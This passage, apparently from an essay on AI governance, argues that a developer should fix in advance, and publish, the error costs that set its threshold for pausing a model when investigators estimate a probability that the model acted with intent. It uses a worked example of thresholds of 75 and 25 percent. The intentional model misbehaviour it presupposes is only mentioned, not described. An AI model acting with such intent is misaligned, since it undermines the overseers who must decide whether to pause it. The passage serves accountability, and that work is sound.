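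Jellema had a good reason for his revision, but a developer could use the same procedure to reject any threshold that would oblige it to act. The developer should therefore revise its costs only between incidents, apply the new figures only to later cases, and publish its reasons. It could still choose self-serving costs in advance, but without knowing which model they would protect, and critics could challenge a particular number. A policy that promises "appropriate action" on "compelling evidence" leaves the developer just as much discretion and gives critics much less to challenge.

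People who would suffer from a missed case should help decide how much weight each kind of error gets. Jellema cites writers who would leave this to lawmakers or appeal courts, and a regulator could do the same for AI. Until one does, the company can calculate the threshold using its own weights and again using its critics'. Suppose the threshold for a pause is 75 percent with the company's weights and 25 percent with the critics'. If investigators report a 10 or 90 percent probability of intent, both thresholds lead to the same decision. If they report 40 percent, the decision depends on whose weights are used, so a company that doesn't pause shouldn't tell the public that the evidence was too weak.
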